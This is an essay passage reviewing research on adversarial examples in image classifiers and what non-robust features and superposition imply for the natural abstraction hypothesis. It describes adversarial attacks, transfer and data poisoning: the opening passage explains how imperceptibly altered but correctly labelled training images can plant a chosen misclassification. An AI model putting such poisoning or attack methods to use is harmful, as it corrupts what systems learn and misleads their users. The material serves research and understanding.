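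Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, points out that the experiment also works in reverse. Someone could change every training picture imperceptibly, leave all the labels correct, and obtain a network that confuses the classes in a way they chose. By his reasoning from the CIFAR-10 figures, the network would give the chosen wrong label 43.7 per cent of the time. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to teach an AI system a human concept with labelled examples, because the examples can look perfect to people and still teach the system something else.

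However, the result also gives some support to defenders of the hypothesis, because it suggests that photographs resemble the pixel world in the relevant way. The final test uses human labels, so the hidden patterns predict "cat" in the ordinary human sense. They may therefore be evidence for a concept people already have, even though people don't recognize the patterns themselves.

A network trained on labels that people supplied will use whatever predicts those labels, so its agreement with people about which pictures show cats is weak evidence that it would have formed the concept on its own. For the hypothesis, it matters more whether the hidden patterns are related to the visible ones, and whether they are useful for anything besides predicting the labels.

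### Bugs as well as features

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, along with replies. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) describe two possible worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples exploit patterns that the network gives weight to, perhaps because it memorised accidents of its training set, but that are useless on new pictures. In World 2, adversarial examples reverse patterns that do help to classify new pictures. If only World 1 were true, a network trained on attacked pictures would learn the useless patterns and fail on ordinary pictures. Since it succeeds, Engstrom and colleagues conclude that World 2 must be at least part of the truth.

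Nakkiran argued that some adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data and others do not. He trained a target network and ten others like it, then searched for changes to images that would fool the target while the other ten still classified the images correctly. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, these attacks fooled the target 98.6 per cent of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary attacks transferred 52.1 per cent of the time.

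He then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of attack:

| Attack used to make the training set (8/255) | New network gives the correct class | New network gives the shifted class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Designed not to transfer | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network learns almost nothing about real classes from attacks that do not transfer. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never meant to claim that *all* adversarial examples come from useful features. They also took this result as support for their explanation of transfer, because the attacks that don't transfer are the ones that contain nothing to learn.

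In the ordinary-attack row, Nakkiran's network followed the visible patterns more often than the hidden ones. Engstrom and colleagues had argued from their own figures (43.7 against 16.2 per cent) that networks can rely more on hidden patterns than on visible ones. Nakkiran's attacks had a different budget and used a smaller network. When he limited the overall length of the change instead, the network followed the hidden patterns slightly more often, at 33.2 against 27.3 per cent. So the hidden patterns are real in all these experiments, but how much a network relies on them depends on the experimental setup.

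Nakkiran also built a task in which he claims there are no non-robust features to learn. Every picture is either all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule separates black from white and withstands changes of up to 0.9, where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its answer on almost every test picture, although it had been robust after one pass through the data. It is hard to argue that the network lacked the concept of a white square after that first pass, or that memorising some wrong labels then gave it an alien one, so this kind of vulnerability is very weak evidence about a network's abstractions.

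Both critics also found problems with the definition of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran calls it vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on pictures outside the data. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, makes a related point with linear features, which are weighted sums of the pixels. If $a$ is the list of weights and the data have mean zero, the correlation that remains under attack is

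$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \;-\; \epsilon\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert_*}{\lVert a \rVert_\Sigma}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the budget, $\lVert a \rVert_*$ is the most that a change of size one can move the weighted sum, and $\lVert a \rVert_\Sigma$ is how much the sum normally varies across the data. For the weak pixels in the pixel world, this gives 0.97 − 1.94 = −0.97, as before.

Goh looked for useful, non-robust features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He decomposed the pictures into basic patterns and found no such features among them, because the fragile patterns were also poor predictors. But he could construct such features in two ways. The first pools many fragile, individually weak patterns into one good predictor, as in the pixel world. The second mixes a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. The mixed feature meets the definition because it predicts the label and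 an attacker can reverse it through the useless part, but all of its predictive power comes from the robust part.

This matters for the hypothesis because a network with contaminated features would recognise cats as people do, but with some interference. If all non-robust features were like this, adversarial examples would be poor evidence of alien concepts. The definition that inspired the next-class experiment allows for this possibility, but the experiment rules it out, as both Goh and Engstrom and colleagues recognise. An attack on a contaminated feature changes only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled pictures would have learned to connect the robust part with the wrong class and failed on ordinary pictures.

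Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network is copying the old one through its labels, which is called distillation. He showed that networks can also learn from an existing model's ordinary labelling mistakes. For instance, a mediocre model may call a horse a frog because the background is green, and a network trained on such mistakes learns that green suggests frogs, which is often true. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment works across architectures, so the new network can't be copying the old one's weights. It could be copying the old one's features, but then those features must be good ones, as they had claimed. The green background example still shows that a pattern can predict a label and be shared between networks without being a separate concept of the animal. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial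 examples to superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions.

### Whether the hidden patterns belong to the visible ones

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many non-robust features respond to small details of the object itself rather than to artefacts of the dataset that happen to accompany it. The texture of a dog's nose, for example, takes up few pixels and is easy to disturb, but it is part of what makes the animal a dog. A network that uses this texture is detecting the same thing as a person, but through a fragile part of it.

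To test this, they combined the two experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on attacked and relabelled pictures, in which only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the networks on pictures rebuilt from a robust network, in which only robust features should be useful. If the hidden patterns were independent of the visible ones, the networks should do no better than chance.

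With random relabelling, the networks scored 21 to 23 per cent on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures, where chance is 10 per cent, and 24 to 31 per cent on the ImageNet animals, where chance is about 11 per cent. With next-class-style relabelling, which guards against leakage, they scored 11 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 24 per cent on the ImageNet animals. Springer and colleagues treat any score above chance in this stricter test as proof of entanglement, since visible patterns should push scores *below* chance. The margin above chance is small on CIFAR-10 but substantial on the ImageNet animals.

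The test depends on the rebuilt pictures having no independent hidden patterns, and the removal experiment gives reason to doubt this. Networks trained on such pictures are still easy to fool, so the pictures probably still contain some non-robust features, which the networks may have recognised. The results are therefore consistent with hidden patterns often being fragments of visible ones, but they don't prove it or show how many hidden patterns are fragments.

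Springer and colleagues also report a result that supports the hypothesis more directly. They rebuilt test pictures from the features of several networks and gave them to an independently trained ordinary network. It classified 58.3 per cent correctly when the source was another ordinary network, 79.9 per cent when the source was very slightly robust, and 69.2 per cent when the source was trained against attacks of length 0.5. A network that recognises pictures rebuilt from another network's features presumably shares those features, so ordinary networks seem to have more in common with moderately robust networks than with one another. When the source was trained against attacks of length 1, accuracy fell to 56.3 per cent, probably because a network that robust ignores many useful patterns.

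The same idea explains why attacks aimed at a particular wrong class rarely transfer from an ordinary network to others, but transfer much better from a slightly robust one. The patterns most widely shared between networks may therefore be the more robust ones. This offers some support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the best source networks are robust only to very small changes in their inputs, so the shared patterns could still include many that people don't use.

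### Whether the patterns serve any other purpose

A natural abstraction should be useful for many purposes, as the angle of a gear is. A pattern that helps with only one task may be a shortcut. Li and colleagues apply this standard to non-robust features, although they were not writing about natural abstractions. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training pictures of one class. A network will learn to use the mark because it predicts the label, even though the mark is not part of what defines the class.

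They compared ordinary supervised training, which uses labels, with three methods that do not:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture and different ones to different pictures.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains a network to fill them in.
- Diffusion training adds random noise to a picture and trains a network to remove it.

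Li and colleagues trained each kind of network on pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features, which they extracted from supervised networks much as Ilyas and colleagues had. They then froze the network and trained a simple linear classifier to read the label from its representation. To make the methods comparable, they divided the resulting accuracy by what the same method achieves from ordinary pictures. These are some of the scores on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, where 1 would mean that nothing had been lost:

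| Training method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, the worst score across all four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful under one way of learning and close to useless under others.

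A low score on this test might mean only that the patterns are faint. The non-robust pictures look like photographs of something other than their labeled class, with faint patterns on top. A method that doesn't use labels will mostly learn about the photographed object, because that object accounts for nearly all the variation between pixels.

One of their further experiments partly answers this. They extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network and added them to unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures. A new contrastive network trained on these pictures reached 41.80 per cent accuracy, while a supervised one reached 22.18 per cent. So a method without labels can pick up faint patterns when they are the kind it tends to use. When they started from random noise instead of photographs, contrastive features gave 60.02 per cent accuracy under contrastive learning, 18.71 per cent under supervised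 learning and 10.09 per cent, which is chance, under masked image modelling. The evidence is less clear for features from the masked-image network, which gave nearly the same accuracy under its own method (22.19 per cent) as under contrastive learning (21.65 per cent).

An attack aimed at one training method can also partly work against another. When Li and colleagues attacked a contrastive network through its own training objective, the accuracy of a classifier built on that network fell only from 78.51 to 70.31 per cent. A simplified attack, which dropped what was specific to contrastive training and only pushed the representation of the altered picture away from that of the original, reduced accuracy to 33.20 per cent.

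Even so, this seems to be the best reply to the relabelling result. The features that carry over between naming, completing and cleaning up pictures are mostly those a robust network uses, and people can usually recognise them. If the world contained a rival set of natural abstractions that people cannot see, we would expect networks to find those useful across all three tasks too. The hidden patterns look more like by-products of each training method. This favours the claims that there is a limited set of broadly useful summaries and that human concepts are among them.

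The study gives less support to the claim that learners converge on natural abstractions. Every method it tested produced a network that attackers could easily fool, so each method seems to learn its own shortcuts alongside the useful features. A defender of the hypothesis can say that learners converge on the useful features, but a system that acts on its concepts will also act on the shortcuts.

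### Blaming the data

A defender can also accept the experiments but argue that they don't seriously threaten the hypothesis, because the training data are badly arranged. On this view, image classifiers are in the middle range of Olah's picture, sometimes called the "valley of confused abstractions". They use the wrong concepts because their data are misleading about how cats and dogs differ, and better systems would use the right ones.

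This defence draws on a simple mathematical model that Ilyas and colleagues put at the end of their paper. Pictures of the two classes form two clusters with normal distributions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. The best classifier is

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{sign}\big(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)$$

Dividing by the covariance makes the classifier rely on directions in which the clusters are narrow, even if their centres are close together there.

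In an invented example, a classifier tells cats from dogs using two measurements, Sturdy and Faint. Sturdy averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Faint averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Faint separates the classes better, because its averages are five standard deviations from zero, while Sturdy's are only two. The best classifier weights Sturdy and Faint 4 to 250 and makes fewer than one error in ten million. But an average cat is only 0.116 from the classifier's decision boundary, compared with about 1.0 from the midpoint between the classes. An attacker can therefore make the classifier label the cat a dog by changing almost nothing except Faint.

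Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training, in this model, doesn't move the centres but makes the learned covariance more equal in all directions. If it adds 0.25 to both variances in the example, the boundary moves out to about 1.0 from the average cat, and accuracy on unaltered pictures falls to about 98 per cent. The classifier then depends mostly on Sturdy, as a person who couldn't see Faint would.

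The model supports the view that the geometry of the data causes the vulnerability, but it doesn't fit the valley very well. Olah blamed a lack of capacity, but the vulnerable classifier here has learned the two clusters exactly and makes the best possible use of them. As in the pixel world, neither more capacity nor more data would help. Ilyas and colleagues also mention a different arrangement, in which some boundary is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust but ordinary training picks a fragile one. "Confused" fairly describes that case. It is unclear whether real photographs are more like that case or the two-cluster model.

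This defence requires conceding that more data of the same kind may not help, because what matters is which kinds of data the learner gets. That makes the defence more reasonable and easier to test. If it is right, networks that learn from moving scenes, or by acting in them, should depend less on hidden patterns than networks trained on still photographs. Li and colleagues' results are only a partial test, because they varied the training method but used only still pictures. All their networks remained vulnerable.

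Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust and interpretable models will require people to build human priors, or assumptions, into training. The defender agrees, and this further concession may be more damaging. If learners reach human concepts only when people build in human assumptions, then the structure of the world is not enough to lead learners to those concepts, contrary to the hypothesis.

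The more specifically human the assumptions have to be, the more this damages the hypothesis. Adversarial training adds only the assumption that tiny changes to the pixels should not matter, which contains no information about cats. Any creature with noisy eyes would need a similar one. If that assumption were enough, the hypothesis could survive with a modest restriction to learners with imperfect senses. But the best network on RobustBench has had a great deal of adversarial training and still fails on more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures under attack, so people must either have a further assumption or have learned from something the pictures leave out.

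## Experiments on how networks store features, and the errors this causes

The relabelling experiment traces adversarial examples to patterns in the training pictures, but they may also come from the way a network stores what it has learned. If a layer has to store more features than it has room for, the features overlap, and an attacker can combine many small overlaps into one large error. A network could then have much the same concepts as people and still make these errors, so they would not necessarily count against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

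### Superposition and interference

A layer of 20 neurons produces 20 numbers for each picture, which are the coordinates of a point in a 20-dimensional space. Researchers who study the internals of networks often assume that each feature, such as fur or wheels, has its own direction in this space. On this assumption, the more fur a picture shows, the further its point lies along the fur direction, and later layers detect fur by measuring that distance.

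A 20-dimensional space has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. A network that stores more than 20 features there has to let some directions overlap. This is superposition, and the false readings that result are interference. If feature $i$ is present in amount $a_i$ and has direction $v_i$, of length 1, the layer's activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Measuring feature $j$ then gives

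$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The first term is the correct reading, and the sum is interference. The overlap $v_i \cdot v_j$ is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

Interference does little harm as long as few features occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features stored in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, so that the overlap between any two is −½. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a network that turns negative readings into zero, as many do, gets all three right. But if all three are present equally, they cancel out, and the network can't distinguish the picture from one with none of them. Most pictures contain only a few of the things a network can recognise, so the extra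 storage is usually worth the occasional error.

### How small changes add up

The overlaps can't all be tiny. For $d$ directions in $m$ dimensions, the Welch bound, a standard result in geometry, gives

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the right-hand side is 400. Dividing by the 9,900 ordered pairs gives an average squared overlap of at least 0.0404, so the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.2.

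Suppose every overlap is about 0.2 in size, some positive and some negative. An attacker wants the network to detect a cat without adding any cat to the picture. They change each of the other 99 features by 0.05, raising those whose overlap with "cat" is positive and lowering the rest. Each change adds only 0.01 to the cat reading, but together they add about 1, as much as an actual cat would. If the signs of the changes were random, they would mostly cancel and typically shift the reading by about 0.1, which a network can ignore by subtracting a small amount from every reading. These figures are only a rough guide, because the overlaps in a real network would be less even.

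The damage from superposition depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. If the attacker may change each feature by at most 0.05, overlap raises the largest possible error in the cat reading from 0.05 to about 1.04, roughly a 21-fold increase. If the limit is on the overall length of the change, overlap makes the largest possible error only $\sqrt{d/m} = \sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as large. In a deep network the errors can also build up, because one layer's false readings are part of the next layer's input.

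This would help a defender of the hypothesis who compares the network to the controller that reads gear angles through an oily lens. Interference would explain what distorts the network's reading of its features and why the distortion rarely matters on ordinary pictures. However, a layer can store features people don't have in superposition just as easily as features they do have. The defender therefore needs evidence that interference causes the vulnerability of real networks, and separate evidence that those networks' features are the ones people have.

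### Toy networks with the right features

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested the first part of this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Networks use more superposition when features are rare, so Gorton and Lewis controlled it by varying how often each feature occurred, from all inputs down to a tenth of them. They measured how much reconstruction error an attacker could cause by changing an input by a tenth of the average input's length.

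Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. With one attack method, the correlation between vulnerability and the number of features stored per dimension was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, probably because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few overlaps to combine.

Making features rarer changes the data as well as how the network stores them, so this result alone doesn't show that superposition is the cause. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make a network harder to attack. They also ran the experiment in reverse, using adversarial training to make the networks robust and then measuring superposition. The robust networks stored fewer features per dimension, and their features interfered about half as much on average. These networks were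 often harder to attack than expected from their amount of superposition, so the layout of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

These networks are vulnerable even though their inputs are already the right features. Unlike the vulnerable observer in the pixel world, which relies on weak evidence, they are vulnerable because of how they store strong evidence.

### Predicting an attack from the layout

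In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) worked out what the best attack on such a network should look like. In their toy task, each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. They could therefore recompute the right answer after every attack and check that it had not changed.

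The network compresses the input $x$ into activations $h = W_e x$, which have fewer dimensions than there are classes. It then scores each class $c$ by measuring $h$ along that class's direction, $w_c$. An attacker who wants class $k$ to beat class $j$ adds a change $\delta$ to the input, which raises the score of $k$ relative to $j$ by

$$(w_k - w_j)^{\top} W_e\, \delta$$

For a change of fixed length, this is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$. The trained networks store the evidence for a class along roughly the same direction they read it from. So the best attack changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to $w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$.

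For example, let three classes have the directions $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and $w_3 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. To turn class 1 into class 2, the attacker changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41. The evidence for class 3 changes most, even though it doesn't affect whether class 2 has more evidence than class 1. If $w_3$ were $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, the evidence for class 3 would not change. This may be why adversarial changes look like noise to people, since they consist largely of features that matter only because of where the network happens to store them.

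Stevinson and colleagues found attacks by following gradients, and these closely matched the predicted attacks. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so a gradient attack should find it whether or not the classes overlap. Shi and colleagues also point out that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

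The controls are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7 per cent for two classes to 11.1 per cent for eight. Overlap may not explain all of that fall, since adding classes probably also narrows the gap between the top two classes. But when Stevinson and colleagues kept one class at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class, as the theory predicts.

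The overlaps also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating a network's layout does not change the overlaps, so the same attacks work best on two networks whose layouts differ only by a rotation. When the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When certain pairs of inputs tended to occur together, 33 per cent transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical layouts, and 98 per cent transferred. So networks can share errors because the structure of the data led them to the same layout, even if nothing is wrong with the features.

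### Interference in image classifiers

For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common kind of image network, and inserted a narrow layer just before the final one. For each successful attack, they measured how far it pushed the score of every class. They then compared this with a prediction from the overlaps between the classes' directions in the final layer, leaving out the original and target classes, which would agree trivially. To make a truck look like a car, for instance, an attack also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". These are the results for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255:

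| Dimensions for the ten classes | Average overlap | Correlation between prediction and attack | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations suggest that attacks exploit interference when there is a lot of it. The pattern was similar on three other image datasets and in two other kinds of network. It also appeared without the narrow layer, when a training penalty on large weights led the network to use fewer dimensions.

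But the last column counts against the view that interference is the main cause. Widening the layer from 2 dimensions to 10 cut the average overlap by four-fifths but left the network almost as easy to fool. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability isn't just a side effect of lost capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rose from 50.2 to 77.2 per cent as the layer widened, while accuracy under attack hardly moved. That is a fair point, but the same figures show that overlap between classes in the final layer can't account for most of these networks' vulnerability. Interference between features in earlier layers might, and the experiment did not control for that. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

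Nobody knows in advance what the features in earlier layers are, so researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions and approximates a layer's activations using only a few of them at a time. More superposition should make this harder. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on an ordinary ResNet18, an image classifier, and on versions of it trained against increasingly strong attacks. At the same sparsity, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

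This is evidence only that making a real network robust reduces its superposition. Gorton and Lewis couldn't test the reverse, because they had no way to reduce superposition in ResNet18. They also used reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition, and said they could think of nothing except reduced superposition that would lower it. But a robust network might ignore fine detail, so that its activations vary in fewer ways and are easier to reconstruct, however much its features overlap. Sparse autoencoders can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

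Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked pictures activate more features. In the last stage of ResNet18, an ordinary picture activated 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, while a picture altered by a strong, many-step attack activated 351. One would expect this increase if attackers combine many small interferences. A weaker, single-step attack raised the average only to 128.

A network's shape might offer another test. If crowded layers cause vulnerability, deep, narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters and similar accuracy, but there is some evidence that they are harder to fool. Xander Davies questioned this reasoning in an online discussion, because two networks that learn the same features with the same number of neurons may have similar amounts of superposition whatever their shape. A narrow layer must carry more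 information per neuron than a wide one if both carry the same total, but a deep network need not carry every feature through every layer, so shape is weak evidence for either side.

### Whether robust networks have less superposition

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction and found that it often fails. They count a layer's effective features with a formula from information theory. If a sparse autoencoder's feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all its activity, the count is

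$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four features with equal shares of the activity give $F = 4$. If one has 97 per cent of the activity and the other three have 1 per cent each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition.

Adversarial training increased the number of effective features in networks that had to distinguish only two classes, sometimes doubling it, but with ten classes it could cut the number by up to 60 per cent. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late layers. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by discarding features if they don't.

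This seems to contradict the ResNet18 result of Gorton and Lewis, although the two experiments used different images and different measures, and both measures depend on sparse autoencoders. Bereska and colleagues warn that their count is useful for comparisons but not as a literal number of features. The count also leaves out how the features are arranged. A network could store more features and still be more robust if the features that matter for its decisions overlap less. So their result refutes the claim that robustness always requires fewer features, but not the claim that interference makes networks vulnerable.

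Even where adversarial training does reduce superposition, the reduction may be a side effect of removing non-robust features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (August 2026) repeated the toy experiment of Gorton and Lewis with 30 features marked in advance as robust and 70 as non-robust. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level of sparsity tested. At the two highest levels, networks trained in the ordinary way dropped none. Elimadi concludes that removing the non-robust features reduces superposition because the network has fewer features left to store.

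The way the features were made makes this result much less surprising. Elimadi multiplied the robust features by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2, so a non-robust feature counts for 900 times less in the squared error that the network is trained to reduce. Judging by the published code, the attacker's budget at the highest sparsity is also about five times the full strength of a non-robust feature. An attacker could add or erase such a feature at will, and ignoring it would barely increase the network's error. The task also has no labels, so these features don't meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features, which requires that they help predict the label. The experiment shows that adversarial training removes faint features in a toy network, within a range of sparsity that Elimadi chose because the effect appears there.

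Still, Elimadi's proposed causal order is plausible, and it weakens some of the earlier evidence. If adversarial training works by removing fragile patterns, it could reduce superposition in toy networks and in ResNet18 even if superposition didn't cause the vulnerability. Experiments that change superposition first and then measure robustness are more informative, but so far researchers have mostly run them in toy networks.

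### Whether interference replaces non-robust features

Nakkiran asked whether adversarial examples are bugs or features, and superposition strengthens the case for bugs. Davies argues that superposition plausibly explains how adversarial examples could be bugs and still be very common, even as models grow. Every network that stores more features than it has dimensions would make errors as a result, and networks trained on similar data would make similar errors. Superposition can therefore explain why attacks are so easy to find, and why they transfer between networks, without appealing to useful hidden patterns.

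The relabelling result is harder to explain this way. Suppose an attacker gets a network to classify a picture of a cat as a deer by slightly changing 99 features that have nothing to do with deer. A new network trained on such pictures should then learn nothing about real deer. The first network's deer feature would be one of Goh's contaminated features, and the next-class version of the experiment shows that not all non-robust features are of that kind.

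Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn something real from attacks because they contain interfering combinations of individually useful circuits. This could be right if the layout of features reflects the world. Stevinson and colleagues' results with vision transformers offer some support, because separately trained networks had similar layouts, with similar classes such as cats and dogs close together. If a feature that overlaps with "deer" in one network also tends to accompany real deer, an attack using it would add weak but genuine evidence of deer. But then the attack would contain a useful, non-robust feature, and superposition would explain only how the network stores and misreads that feature.

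Adversarial examples can also arise without superposition. The observer who averages 10,000 weak pixels is easy to fool but stores only a single number, so there is nothing for it to overlap with. Nakkiran's network for black and white squares became vulnerable by memorising wrong labels, which has no obvious connection with superposition. The best current view seems to be that superposition completes the account based on non-robust features rather than replacing it. A fragile pattern in the data gives an attacker something to change, and overlap between features in the network can make that change affect the output more than it should.

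This defense of the natural abstraction hypothesis therefore succeeds only partly. Some of a network's errors under attack may come from misreading features that people also use, and those errors are very weak evidence that the network's concepts differ from people's. But the network also uses patterns that people don't see, and storing those patterns more cleanly would not turn them into features that people use.

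### An experiment that could decide

To find out how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from interference, researchers would have to reduce the overlap between its features without changing anything else. Stevinson and colleagues ran a toy control in which attacks disappeared, but it does not quite meet this condition. As Shi and colleagues note, the control changes the layer's width relative to the number of classes, and it leaves out the case of a fixed-width network with more features than dimensions.

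A cleaner version would train two image classifiers of the same size on the same pictures, and penalise overlap in one of them without training it on attacks. If both reached the same ordinary accuracy but the one with less overlap withstood strong attacks much better, interference would be a major cause of vulnerability. If both were equally easy to fool, fragile patterns in the data would be the better explanation. As a second test, the relabelling experiment could be repeated using attacks on the network with less overlap, which should contain less interference. If a new network trained on these attacks learned more about real cats and deer, the interference had only been adding noise to useful patterns. If it learned nothing, the earlier success probably depended on how the first network stored its features.

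Shi and colleagues describe a method that might serve as a starting point. Kong and colleagues (2026) split each neuron into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. This made each neuron respond to fewer unrelated things and made image classifiers more accurate, although splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well. Nobody seems to have checked whether splitting neurons also makes the classifiers harder to fool.

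The main obstacle is that researchers can't yet list the features of a real network, so they can't be sure that a penalty has separated the right ones. Even a correct list might not be enough. When two layers store features in superposition, the weights between them are in superposition too, according to a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on the internals of networks. Some of the connections researchers found between features would then be products of interference, and researchers would need to do further work to separate these from the connections the network needs.

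## How much of image space a network assigns to one concept

Researchers can't yet list the features inside a real network, but they can test which pictures it classifies as cats. Salvatore and colleagues did this for image classifiers and for CLIP. They found that an ordinary network confidently labels an enormous variety of pictures "cat", nearly all of which look like static to people. They call this mismatch exponential misalignment and argue that it causes adversarial examples. If they are right, networks and people are very far from converging on the same concepts.

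### Perceptual manifolds and their dimension

A network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ is the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class:

$$PM_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in an image, $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability the network assigns to class $c$ for image $x$, and $p_0$ is a threshold, usually 0.9.

To sample from this set, Salvatore and colleagues start with random noise, drawing each pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1. They then run an ordinary gradient attack on the noise, with no limit on how much it can change the image, until the network's probability for "cat" passes 0.9.

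They estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their main directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix):

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is $D$ if the samples vary equally in all $D$ directions, and 1 if they vary in only one. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

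The other measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is more than $m$ times as far away as the nearest with probability $m^{-d}$. For example, it is more than 10 per cent farther away about 15 per cent of the time in 20 dimensions, and practically never in 500. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so for high-dimensional sets this method gives only a lower bound on the dimension.

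These are the participation ratios:

| Network and class | Numbers per picture | Network's set | Natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, average class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network (ResNet-50) | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small pictures | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
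| CLIP, a string of random letters | 150,528 | over 135,000 | none exist |

The neighbour method gives at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. Volume grows exponentially with dimension, hence the word "exponential". If each dimension had only two distinguishable settings, 10 dimensions would allow about a thousand pictures and 3,060 would allow about $10^{921}$.

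### Why a set that fills the space is close to every image

The more directions a set extends in, the fewer directions there are in which a picture can be far from it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which the perceptual manifold is a filled ellipsoid of $d$ dimensions, placed at random in the $D$-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about

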